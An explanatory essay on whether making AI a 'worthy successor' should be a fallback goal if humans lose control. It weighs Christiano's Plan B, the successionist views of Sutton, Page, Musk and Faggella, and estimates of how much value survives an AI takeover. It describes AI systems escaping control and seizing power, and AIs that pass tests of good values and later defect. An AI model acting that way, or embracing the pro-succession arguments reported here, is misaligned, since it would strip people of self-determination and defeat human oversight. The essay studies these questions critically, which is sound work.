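# Should Making AI a Worthy Successor Be a Fallback Goal in Case Humans Lose Control?

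## What the fallback goal is and how it differs from wanting AI to replace humanity

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their human operators want. Researchers don't yet have a method they trust for systems far more capable than people, and some have asked what to aim for if alignment fails. One proposal is to make AI a worthy successor, so that it would do something worthwhile with the future if humans lost control. Supporters would much rather humans kept control and treat this goal as a backup. Critics answer that human control is the only acceptable aim, and that planning for a successor makes losing control more likely.

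Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, set out the proposal in 2018. He imagined human-made AI systems spreading through the universe and achieving their goals, and he saw two ways this could be good. The AI might be aligned, so that its success is also its operators' success. Or it might be unaligned and pursue its own aims, but still flourish in a way people could be glad of. Christiano spent most of his time on the aligned route and called the other a "plausible plan B".

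Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, to describe an AI that is trying to do what its owner wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its owner likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the owner prefers oranges. An AI can have good aims without being aligned, since a civilization of digital minds could care about things that people would admire without taking instructions from anyone. Some readers objected that an AI with good aims must be aligned by definition, which would leave Plan B with no content, but this objection fails under Christiano's definition.

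Still, Christiano strongly preferred aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that would probably turn out well. His reason was option value, the value of keeping a decision open until one understands it better. People do not know what kinds of life they would want to fill the universe with, and he saw no sign that they would work this out before building powerful AI. With an aligned AI, they could keep thinking about it and might still decide to fill the galaxies with valuable artificial minds, but handing the world to an unaligned AI would end that deliberation.

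Suppose, as a made-up example, that a candidate successor has a 70% chance of using the future splendidly (worth 100) and a 30% chance of wasting it (worth 0), while a future under human direction is certain to be worth 80. Giving the candidate control now is worth 70 on average. Keeping an aligned AI, studying the candidate, and giving it control only if it proves good is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94, which is better than either giving up control now or never giving it up. But this calculation assumes that alignment works. If an attempt at alignment succeeds with probability *p*, and failure leaves nothing of value, the attempt is worth 94*p*, which is less than 70 when *p* is under about 0.74. Plan B is a proposal for cases below that threshold. The threshold depends on the made-up inputs, and the example overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that study has no downsides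 and always gives the right answer.

### Four aims that people confuse

Much of the argument over successors goes wrong because people use similar words for different plans. At least four need separating.

| Aim | What people do | Is the AI aligned? | Is it the first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback by choice | Deliberately build an AI they judge to be a good successor, because alignment has proved too hard | No | No |
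| Fallback as insurance | Keep trying to stay in control, and also shape the AI so that it would behave well if control failed | They are trying to make it so | No |
| Handover | Deliberately give lasting control of society to an AI | Yes, in their judgment | For some advocates |
| Successionism | Let AI replace humans as the main shaper of the future | Not required, and some think it wrong | Yes |

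In Christiano's Plan B, people deliberately build an unaligned AI after judging that it passes his test for a good successor, which compares it with a gamble on extinction. The more common worry is that an AI will escape control without anyone's consent, and preparing for that is insurance. Building a successor on purpose requires high confidence that this particular AI will use the future well, because the builders give up a chance of control. Insurance is worthwhile if it merely makes the AI better than it would otherwise have been. But a deliberate builder can choose any design, while people preparing for a loss of control have to work with the system that people are trying to keep obedient, and give it good independent values without making it less obedient.

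Option value is a strong reason not to build a successor while alignment still has a fair chance, but it is not a direct objection to having a worthy successor as a fallback goal, because people who want one only as insurance still try to keep the decision in human hands.

Handover plans assume that alignment has succeeded. The scenario *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and coauthors, is a current example. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Émile Torres, a hostile critic of the project, describes its "Plan A" as a future in which people willingly give all the power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences. Whether or not that is wise, the people in this scenario are not making the best of a failed alignment effort.

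Successionists do not regard AI taking control as a misfortune. The journalist Sigal Samuel, whose definition Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes them as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and that aligning it with human values is wrong. Torres dislikes the label because it leaves out a larger group who want humans to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The investor Peter Thiel may be one of them. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that when an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should endure, he hesitated at length, said yes, and then called for radical transformation of the body and mind. By Torres's account, people who hope for such a transformation want an aligned AI to bring it about, so they share Christiano's first preference, unlike successionists.

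### Succession as a first choice

The wish for AI successors is much older than Plan B. In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligent machines to children. He expected them to outgrow their makers, work for them for a while, and then seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an aged parent. Moravec was cheerful about this, and he also described how a person might join the machines by moving their mind into one.

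Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would fight to prevent it, and the war would kill billions. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings. He was less cheerful than Moravec, but he at least recognized that a great many people might refuse to be succeeded, a difficulty that Moravec's family picture obscures.

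The most famous exchange on the subject is an argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015, which the physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0*. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, cites the *Wall Street Journal* for Page's view that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark also reports that Page called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who looks down on a form of life because it runs on silicon. Musk has told the story himself and gives it as a reason for co-founding OpenAI, so he is hardly a neutral witness, and Tegmark's institute had received a large donation from him that year. Page does not appear to have confirmed the exchange in public. It is reasonable to believe that he defended digital life, but the exact insult is less certain.

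Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible, brought a related attitude to a wider audience. Its founders said they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence. This attitude is weaker than successionism, because someone can be indifferent to what minds are made of and still object to AI pushing humans aside. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, goes further. He treats creating a "worthy successor" as the purpose of building general AI, and he sets out criteria the successor would have to meet.

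### Does "inevitable" support "welcome"?

Richard Sutton has made the most developed recent case. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn by trial and error, and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
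2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but they are less secure than that suggests. The lack of consensus reflects present politics, which can change. Sutton had already heard Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google challenge the idea that power flows to intelligence at a 2023 panel in Toronto, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Agüera y Arcas complained that people equate intelligence with dominance, and said that history holds virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to reconcile with the number of animals that humans have hunted to extinction. Sutton agreed with him and said that he wanted to get away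 from dominance, which is in tension with the last step of his own argument. The panelists also agreed that technical progress can look inevitable when it is not, and that individual decisions can matter.

Even if the four steps hold, the conclusion is modest. It covers "augmented humans" as well as machines, so people need not disappear, and it gives no date. Sutton also told Patel that the possible successions include both good and bad outcomes. The argument gives no reason to welcome succession, just as the certainty of death doesn't make a particular death welcome. If succession is coming but people can still affect who takes over and when, the natural response is to work on both, by delaying it and by insuring against a bad successor. If people can't affect either, embracing succession is as pointless as resisting it.

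At a Shanghai conference in September 2025, Sutton laid out the same four points and then said that people should embrace the change "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The four points don't by themselves justify welcoming the change, but he gave several reasons for doing so in the interview with Patel. He said that understanding the mind is an ancient human ambition and that success at it is something to be proud of. He also sees the universe as passing from an age of replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of designed things whose makers do understand them. He thinks it is partly up to us whether to see AIs as offspring or as strangers. He is also open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad".

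Patel questioned whether kinship justifies trust. Nazis were humans too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about giving them power. On openness to change, he gave the example of Russia under the tsar, where a person could be right that things were going badly and still want to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. This seems to me a complete answer to overly general arguments for change, because dissatisfaction with the present is not a reason to prefer any particular replacement. Patel also mentioned "entities we don't fully understand", which undercuts the talk of design. Sutton might reply that he means future systems, since he considers today's language models a dead end, but then he is proud of machines that nobody has built.

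Patel and Sutton came closest to agreeing when they discussed children. Patel suggested that parents try to give their children sound values without planning their careers, and that people might do the same for AI. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he added the condition that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. Torres asserts that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence to take over. Torres offers no survey to support this, but a succession would fail Sutton's condition even if only a large minority objected.

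Sutton also made a moral argument at the Toronto panel. He said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that in some settings they might be more like citizens than tools. But treating an AI decently doesn't require giving it control of the future. Christiano had already agreed in 2018 that people should not mistreat a conscious AI, while warning that compassion for it could lead them to approve of whatever it chose to do with the universe.

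### Musk's bootloader

Musk, the supposed speciesist, has changed his own position over time. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes Musk in 2014 hoping that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in April 2025 saying that they increasingly appeared to be. On October 5, 2026, he wrote approvingly that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reproduces the post and some reactions to it, including that of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines.

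That reading goes a little beyond the words. The post defines success without reference to human survival, but it does not call for removing anyone, and a bootloader usually stays on the disk after its work is done. Two months later, on a podcast that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), Musk backed away from reducing humanity to a bootloader and described people as civilization's most dependable safety net. He reasoned that humans have shown they can last on Earth, while digital superintelligence has not yet been shown to be reliable. That reason for keeping humans around would no longer hold if the machines proved reliable.

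### Why the question is pressing

For most of the years since 2018, Plan B was a topic for speculation, but Christiano now thinks the situation it was meant for could arise soon. Giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control Earth, and that a person would have no more chance of stopping them than of stopping the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%.

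Christiano also called takeover a "terrible situation". He said that many people would probably die, and that even if they did not, it would end human self-determination. This is consistent with Plan B. In 2018 he was mainly asking what an AI that people had chosen for its good aims would do with the other stars and galaxies. The takeover he now fears would come from whichever system escaped human control first, and he is concerned with the harm to people on Earth.

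His advice in 2026 is that the labs slow down by pausing further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. In the terms of the earlier example, this is an attempt to raise *p*, and option value is as much a reason to do it as to work on alignment. A short deadline also hurts the fallback by choice most, because judging whether an alien mind deserves the future is slow work that people have barely started. Insurance requires less, and developers could attempt it in the training they already do.

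## Deciding which AIs would count as worthy successors

Christiano counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI.

Let extinction be worth 0 and aligned AI be worth 1. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. This standard is demanding. If a candidate would either match an aligned AI or produce nothing of value, people would have to be more than 90% sure that it would match an aligned AI. An aligned AI meets the standard automatically, because putting it in charge doesn't take control away from anyone, so the interesting question is which unaligned AIs meet it.

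The hypothetical candidate from the earlier example is worth about 0.74 on this scale, below the 0.9 threshold, even though it was the better choice when alignment was unlikely enough to succeed. The threshold identifies AIs so good that people could reasonably choose them even when alignment was likely to work, so it doesn't determine when to hand over the world. For that decision, if alignment succeeds with probability *p* and failure leaves a future worth *u*, the candidate must be worth more than *p* + (1 − *p*)*u*. If *p* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.3, for example, it must be worth more than 0.93.

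All of this assumes that someone is choosing the successor. If an AI escapes, the only relevant comparison is with the AI that would otherwise have escaped. On the same scale, where an aligned AI is worth 1, an AI worth 0.3 falls far short of passing Christiano's test but is still better than one worth 0.2. If the chance of escape is 30%, raising the escaped AI's value from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the expected value of the future.

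The scale also continues below zero. One of Christiano's readers, who cares most about reducing suffering, would be content with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create much more suffering. This reader worried that pain might be an efficient way to control worker robots or digital subordinates. If so, an AI indifferent to suffering could produce enormous amounts of it. Another reader pointed out that a worthless AI could be worse than a nuclear war if it expanded through space, since it might take galaxies that valuable alien life would otherwise have used. Moving an AI from −0.5 to 0 gains as much as moving one from 0.4 to 0.9. People who only want insurance can therefore concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, which may be much easier than designing a good successor.

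### What the AI wants matters more than what it feels

Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. A conscious AI might suffer when people mistreat it and still want to cover the galaxies with something worthless, while an AI with no feelings might want to fill them with happy people. He thinks what the AI wants matters far more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because an AI that controls the universe's resources will use them to get what it wants.

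Christiano went further in reply to a reader who hoped to predict how much good experience each possible future would contain. He considered an AI that wants a great many objects of some kind, where the objects happen to be conscious and have pleasant lives. He doubted that this would produce much value compared with what was possible, since nobody would be trying to make the lives good. The reader answered that there might be no single agent in charge. The future could belong to a population of artificial creatures with muddled, inconsistent wants and worthwhile experiences, shaped by evolution and social pressures. What the creatures feel would matter much more there. Christiano's ranking is sound for an AI that plans and controls the future, but weaker for a population of AIs that nobody controls.

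Many people expect to be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. Christiano suspects that these people are thinking of children. He says it would be just as accurate to think of corporations, and asks readers to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange machine version of profit. Such a future might have moral value, but it isn't obvious that it would.

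He doesn't consider either comparison accurate, but the corporation is a better warning than the usual one, an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* treats the paperclip maximizer as a stereotype and suggests that it explains much of people's pessimism, because it leads them to assume that an unaligned AI would have alien or random preferences. Humans founded and staff PepsiCo, and it makes money by selling people things they like, so its aims are neither alien nor random. But it is useful to people only because it needs customers, and an automated version that controlled the world's resources wouldn't need any. An AI could likewise come out of human culture, do useful work for years, and still have aims that nobody would choose for the universe.

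### Why some unaligned AIs might pass

Christiano often heard the opposite view from alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He first answered with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be uneasy about Earth mistreating the inhabitants of Alpha Centauri. If alignment is hard, humanity and an unaligned AI may be in a similar situation, with humanity holding all the power only because it got here first. A "good cosmic citizen" might then prefer to hand over control rather than risk extinction to protect its own position.

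This argument applies the golden rule to AIs that don't exist yet. Inhabitants of Alpha Centauri would already exist and could be wronged, but an AI that nobody builds has no interests to neglect. The golden rule covers how to treat others, and it is much less clear that it requires people to create others and give them a universe. Christiano had a different reservation. He would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as humanity, but he expected real AIs to be different.

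He then described an AI that would come from roughly that range:

1. People simulate an Earth-like planet, restarting as needed, until evolution produces intelligent beings and a civilization.
2. They stop when the civilization is slightly less mature than their own, before it builds advanced AI.
3. They test whether the civilization is "nice", meaning that it would itself give control to a simulated alien civilization if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction.
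4. If it passes, they show it the real world and hand it the keys.

The simulated beings would be less advanced than their makers, but they would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster. They would have little to fear from ecological disaster. They would also find it easier to align the AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

If every civilization followed this plan, each would give up its home and receive another one inside another civilization's simulation. Nobody would lose resources overall or face the 10% risk of extinction, so Christiano thinks everyone would be better off. Without step 3, selfish civilizations would keep their own worlds and collect new ones from generous civilizations. Step 3 limits the trade to generous civilizations, so selfish ones still face the risk of extinction. If only one civilization in ten is willing to trade, people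 have to run about ten simulations to find a partner. He thought they could save effort by simulating individuals and small groups as they made the relevant decisions, and that a population of 100,000 might be enough to predict what the modern human world would do.

The argument so far is for people who care about fairness between civilizations. Christiano also offered a reason that might persuade a selfish person. People considering the plan can't be sure that they are the ones running the simulation. They might be the ones being tested in somebody else's, in which case they would get out by agreeing to the plan.

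A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this depends on the odds. Suppose a selfish civilization values its own survival with an aligned AI at 1 and handing its world to aliens at 0. Let *s* be the probability that it is inside a test, where civilizations receive a world if they pass and nothing if they fail. Agreeing to the plan is worth *s*. Refusing is worth 0.9(1 − *s*), since refusal has value only outside the simulation. Agreeing is better when *s* is above about 0.47. If the civilization is less selfish and values a world run by aliens at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.29.

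Christiano wrote that people don't have much reason to think they are outside such a test, but he also called the plan a "hideously intractable" way to make an AI. If it is, few civilizations will ever run such a test or find themselves inside one, which gives people a reason to think they are outside. The selfish version of the argument is therefore much weaker than the appeal to fairness.

The two reasons also overlap. A reader asked whether Christiano was counting the same intuition twice, once by caring about aliens directly and again through updateless decision theory. Under that theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which position it was in. Christiano partly agreed, conceding that if decision theory explains the appeal of the golden rule, the golden rule is weaker evidence that people value aliens for their own sake.

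He offered this simulation as a counterexample to the claim that no unaligned AI would be a good successor, not as a proposal to build one. He thought that if any unaligned AIs would be good successors, many probably would, because moral value is unlikely to depend on small details of a civilization's history. Making the simulated planets 10% smaller shouldn't matter much, nor should nudging chance events in favor of life. Someone could keep making changes like these to reach designs that need less computation, but a system that companies train to predict text and complete tasks differs greatly from an evolved society, so the example doesn't show whether any such system would be a good successor.

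### Is finding a good successor any easier than alignment?

Christiano's narrow definition of alignment answers the complaint that a good successor is just an aligned AI under another name. The reader who made this complaint about the simulated civilization accepted the answer, but still held that an AI's moral worth depends on what it does, whether its values came from deliberate design or from a rerun of evolution. That point is correct, and it applies to the whole proposal, since people can only judge a successor by standards they hold. But the successor doesn't need to share their tastes. One reader suggested asking, "could I imagine wanting that by only changing non-essential facts?" A civilization with unfamiliar art would easily pass this test. It is hard to say which facts about a person are essential, though, and the reader had no answer.

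A more technical objection was that the niceness test is recursive. A civilization that would give control to anybody is a bad choice, because choosing it amounts to choosing a civilization at random. People need one that checks whether its own successor is nice, and that successor must check the next, so the definition of "nice" refers to itself. Perfect simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulated civilization uses less computing power than its simulators have, and any civilization it simulates uses even less, so control would only ever pass to smaller and smaller civilizations. People would have to predict what the aliens would do instead of watching them do it. The critic thought this might be about as hard as alignment, and that anyone who could make such predictions might be able to use them to align AIs built from simulated evolution.

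Christiano thought the difficulty was manageable. The simulators could estimate the probability that an alien civilization runs the same scheme, then let it out with that probability, and they would recognize someone building an AI when they saw it. They could fake the result of the aliens' project and watch the reaction, since simulating a person who believes they have seen the output of a huge computation takes far less computing power than running it. They could also rerun history under many conditions, and even recruit some of the aliens to explain how the others make decisions.

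His reply deals fairly well with the shortage of computing power but does less to show that the results would be trustworthy. He admitted that the argument depends on whether a civilization could look nice and later defect, and that a fair test requires the aliens to believe they evolved naturally. But his appeal to selfish civilizations relies on their suspecting a test. A civilization that agreed for that reason would pass, learn that the test was over when it was given control, and lose that motive for behaving well. Testing a real AI for good values raises the same problem if the AI can tell it is being tested.

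The discussion also drew a useful distinction between two kinds of successor. A directly good successor does things with the reachable universe that are good by human standards. An indirectly good successor is valuable because handing it control leads, through the kind of exchange in the simulation argument, to an aligned AI gaining control somewhere far away. Christiano accepted the distinction and leaned slightly toward caring more about the indirect kind, though he thought difficult questions in decision theory made the two kinds hard to separate. In practice, the direct kind deserves priority. People can at least study what an AI wants, whereas the indirect benefit depends on the behavior of civilizations that nobody has observed. The indirect benefit also depends on people choosing to hand over control, so it gives little reassurance if the AI escapes.

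### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella has a grander idea of a successor. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his written definition: an entity with greater capability and intelligence than all of humanity, greater ability to survive, and "(subsequently)" greater moral value. Elsewhere Faggella describes it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it determine the future of life. This description sounds like Christiano's test, but Faggella doesn't say what people should be willing to risk or give up for such an AI.

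Faggella looks for two traits, and one is consciousness. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness is a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity is the torch that carries it for now, and a better carrier might spread it much further and create kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. The audience, which included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, had told them AI could remain just a tool, but Faggella said most of the room disagreed.

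The other trait is the continued growth of life's powers, which Faggella calls "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes the word to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro used to hold similar views but now rejects them. Faggella gave more concrete examples on Sutner's podcast, saying that a posthuman intelligence might populate galaxies or escape into other dimensions. He also said there that people probably won't have much control over how humanity fades out, but could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". This sounds closer to planning a fallback than his talk of AI's purpose would suggest.

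To check whether an AI is conscious, researchers would have to look inside it for the kinds of processing that scientific theories associate with consciousness, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. The theories disagree, so researchers could at best estimate a probability. Growth in powers is easier to measure. Researchers could record whether an AI masters new kinds of problem without help, recovers from damage, and keeps improving after its designers stop working on it. But these abilities would also make an AI hard to contain, so a convincing demonstration might come too late to be useful. A short trial also can't show that the growth will continue for millions of years.

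Neither trait shows what the AI is trying to do. An automated PepsiCo that was conscious and never stopped expanding would have both, and Christiano would still reject it if its version of profit was worthless. An unconscious AI devoted to filling the galaxies with flourishing people would fail on consciousness, yet it might easily score above 0.9. Faggella could reasonably reply that he wants a successor that creates bliss, and that a profit-seeker wouldn't. But this adds a requirement about the AI's aims, and its worthiness would then depend mostly on those aims. The word "subsequently" in his definition obscures this by making moral value follow from capability. Christiano denies that greater intelligence implies greater moral value, and history supports him, since many of the most capable human institutions have done great harm.

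An AI company researcher at the New York gathering had an even weaker criterion. He told Vox's reporter that he could accept human extinction because AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. Every large language model would meet this criterion, however badly it behaved.

On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, Faggella has asked many scientists and philosophers what a worthy successor would be, and the episode titles show how little they agree. The astronomer Martin Rees's episode is called "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and the economist Robin Hanson's is called "A Successor Must be Adaptive". In September 2026 Faggella spoke to the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks humanity's overriding duty is to phase out suffering throughout the living world. An adaptive AI that used pain to manage its workers might meet Hanson's requirement as the title states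 it, but Pearce would consider it a catastrophe.

Samuel objects to all such lists because, he argues, value is always value to someone, so no cosmic standard exists by which AI could outrank humanity. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to infer an AI's moral worth from its abilities, but it has less force against Christiano, whose test openly depends on what a particular person would prefer. However, people can get very different results from that test. One of his readers valued a flourishing paperclip maximizer only a little less than humanity's distant descendants, whose values he expected to find almost as strange. Christiano replied that if paperclips are halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding them is still nearly as important as avoiding extinction. The reader answered that if they are 99% of the way there, they are pretty good. The test provides no way to decide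 which figure is right.

The two approaches can still work together. People can use Faggella's question about what the AI is to decide what to look for, and Christiano's question about what they would give up for it to compare it with the alternatives. Neither approach offers a good way to describe the aims a successor should have when people are unsure of their own. A commenter on the essay *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* suggests that a successor should take the interests of all sentient beings into account, but wonders whether even that standard is too human.

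In an essay on handing control to AIs, the research organization Forethought favors AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions are far from current practice. This criterion avoids settling ethical questions in advance. The essay's author worries about AIs that lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century, and about amoral profit-maximizers taking most of the world's resources. The author adds that someone could oppose any handover and still think that, if one happens, it should be to reflective AIs. The criterion suits a fallback because a reflective AI would at least continue the deliberation that Christiano wanted to protect, though people would not have the final say. Researchers can begin to test for it by giving an AI good and bad moral arguments and seeing whether only the good ones change its mind, but they would first need to agree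 on which arguments are good.

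## Estimating how much value would survive a loss of control

People who build an unaligned AI lose the value that an aligned one would have produced, but the unaligned AI's own use of the universe offsets some fraction of that loss, called the recovered share, *r*. In 2018 Christiano guessed that *r* was 25%, and warned that with more thought his estimate could fall to 0% or rise above 90%.

On the earlier scale from extinction (0) to aligned AI (1), an unaligned AI is worth *r* on average. If *r* is 0.25, losing control destroys three quarters of the future's value, and if *r* is 0.9, it destroys a tenth. Because *r* leaves out what happens on Earth, someone can think it is high and still expect a takeover to be a catastrophe for everyone alive.

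He gave no derivation, and an average of 25% fits very different situations. Every unaligned AI might achieve a quarter of what is possible, or one in four might do as well as an aligned AI and the rest achieve nothing. Learning to tell unaligned AIs apart before building one could help a lot in the second case, but not in the first.

### Why some expect almost nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2009 that a future without human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He thinks human values have many parts and that losing just one can ruin everything. His main example is boredom. A mind that cared about nearly everything people care about but never got bored might find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Similarly, a mind that wanted the feeling of making discoveries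 and helping friends, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, could settle for the feelings.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without human boredom, even if boredom is useful. He draws on the standard machine learning problem of how to divide effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. An efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful, then repeats the best option. Humans keep wanting novelty after that point, so he considers human boredom an accident of evolution that a designed mind needn't share. In the discussion that followed, he rated the chance of an evolved alien species having this kind of boredom as medium, and the chance for a paperclip maximizer as low.

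Not everyone agrees that an endlessly repeated good experience would be worthless, and someone who cares only about pleasure might be delighted with it. A deeper problem is that people's values also differ. If a small difference in values ruins the future once a powerful mind pushes it to an extreme, then a future shaped by a stranger's values could be nearly worthless to you. That would make aligned AI less valuable and so raise *r*, which is a fraction of what aligned AI would achieve. Yudkowsky's argument is also strongest for a single mind that pursues one goal without opposition. Several readers expected competing AIs to produce a more complex future, though a complex future wouldn't necessarily be valuable.

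In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2023), answers the charge that MIRI's position is prejudiced against machines. He would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future with their own kinds of fun. But he points out that the wish for everyone to flourish, aliens included, is itself a human value. People may wish an ant queen well, but that doesn't make her care about them. Developers would therefore have to get this wish into an AI like any other value, and Soares doesn't think they are on track to do so. He states this position without arguing for it at length.

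Christiano objected in the comments, though not to the claim in the title. He thinks people care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. Since humans are the only example so far, he finds it hard to be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all. Soares paraphrased this as starting near a 50% chance that an AI would care, which the peculiarities of human evolution might lower to 10% but not to 0.1%. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind in this way and AIs produced by machine learning have roughly no chance.

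This disagreement matters a great deal for whether people survive a takeover, but hardly matters for *r*. Christiano had in mind an AI that might leave people a trillionth of the universe's resources. That could be enough for everyone on Earth to live well, but if the AI wasted the rest, *r* would still be about a trillionth. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

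In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this pessimism to the way companies train AI. A critical review, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, summarizes part of their reasoning. Training can only reward what an AI does in the situations it meets during training. It never has the option of replacing people with puppets in those situations, so developers can't train it not to. An AI might follow instructions at first and then pursue any of a huge number of unexpected outcomes, most of which people wouldn't survive. The reviewer thinks the argument has some merit but doesn't justify the book's confidence. The number of fatal outcomes is weak evidence unless training selects among the possible outcomes more or less at random, and the text that AIs learn from is full of human ideas about what is worth wanting.

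### Why the share might be high

Those human ideas are part of Matthew Barnett's case for a much higher figure. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett takes the view of a total utilitarian, who wants the universe to contain as much well-being as possible and doesn't care whose it is. On that view, he says, aligned AIs are better than unaligned ones only if they are more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. He finds only weak reasons to believe either.

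He notes that many people believe both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If evolution produced consciousness more than once, it may not be rare. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an unaligned AI could process information that way as well as an aligned one. An odd goal doesn't rule out consciousness either, since an AI might get the same real satisfaction from a paperclip that people get from owning a luxury watch.

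Barnett argues that humans care little about creating conscious beings for their own sake, which sets a low bar for unaligned AI to match. Few people are total utilitarians, and people most often create conscious creatures to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Many would protect a wilderness even if data centers on the same land could support immense numbers of happy digital minds. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. The number of conscious minds would then depend on whether such minds were the cheapest way to produce goods, and that would be much the same with unaligned AI. On this view *r* could be close to 1 or even above it. Barnett still thinks alignment is clearly good for the people alive today.

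The best reply in the discussion is that economic production won't create most future beings. People who reflect for a long time may become more altruistic, and some may create good lives on purpose. Even a few such people could matter. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in a human future 1% of resources go to people who deliberately create flourishing lives, and that each unit they spend does 1,000 times as much good as a unit of ordinary consumption. The total value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99, and the altruists account for 91% of it. If the unaligned AIs include no altruists, their future is worth 1 and *r* is about 0.09. If they devote 0.5% of resources to altruism, half the human share, *r* is about 0.55.

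Barnett could answer that AIs trained on human writing may also include altruists, perhaps more of them. That is possible, but his argument about consumption doesn't show it. If deliberate altruism is as effective as in this example, *r* depends mainly on whether training produces AIs that care about others for their own sake.

There is a little evidence that it sometimes does. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, compares two futures. One follows what the company's model Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and had thought longer, and the other does the same for a median human. Hubinger calls the choice close and would probably pick Claude. This is one researcher's impression, and a single median human is a much easier standard to beat than humanity deliberating together with the help of aligned AI. Hubinger is also very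 worried about the alignment of future models.

### Would anyone be there to benefit?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody in it to benefit, which he called a Disneyland without children. An outside observer would see only a rich and busy civilization. Competition might produce such a society without anyone wanting it, if unconscious systems did every job more cheaply than conscious ones.

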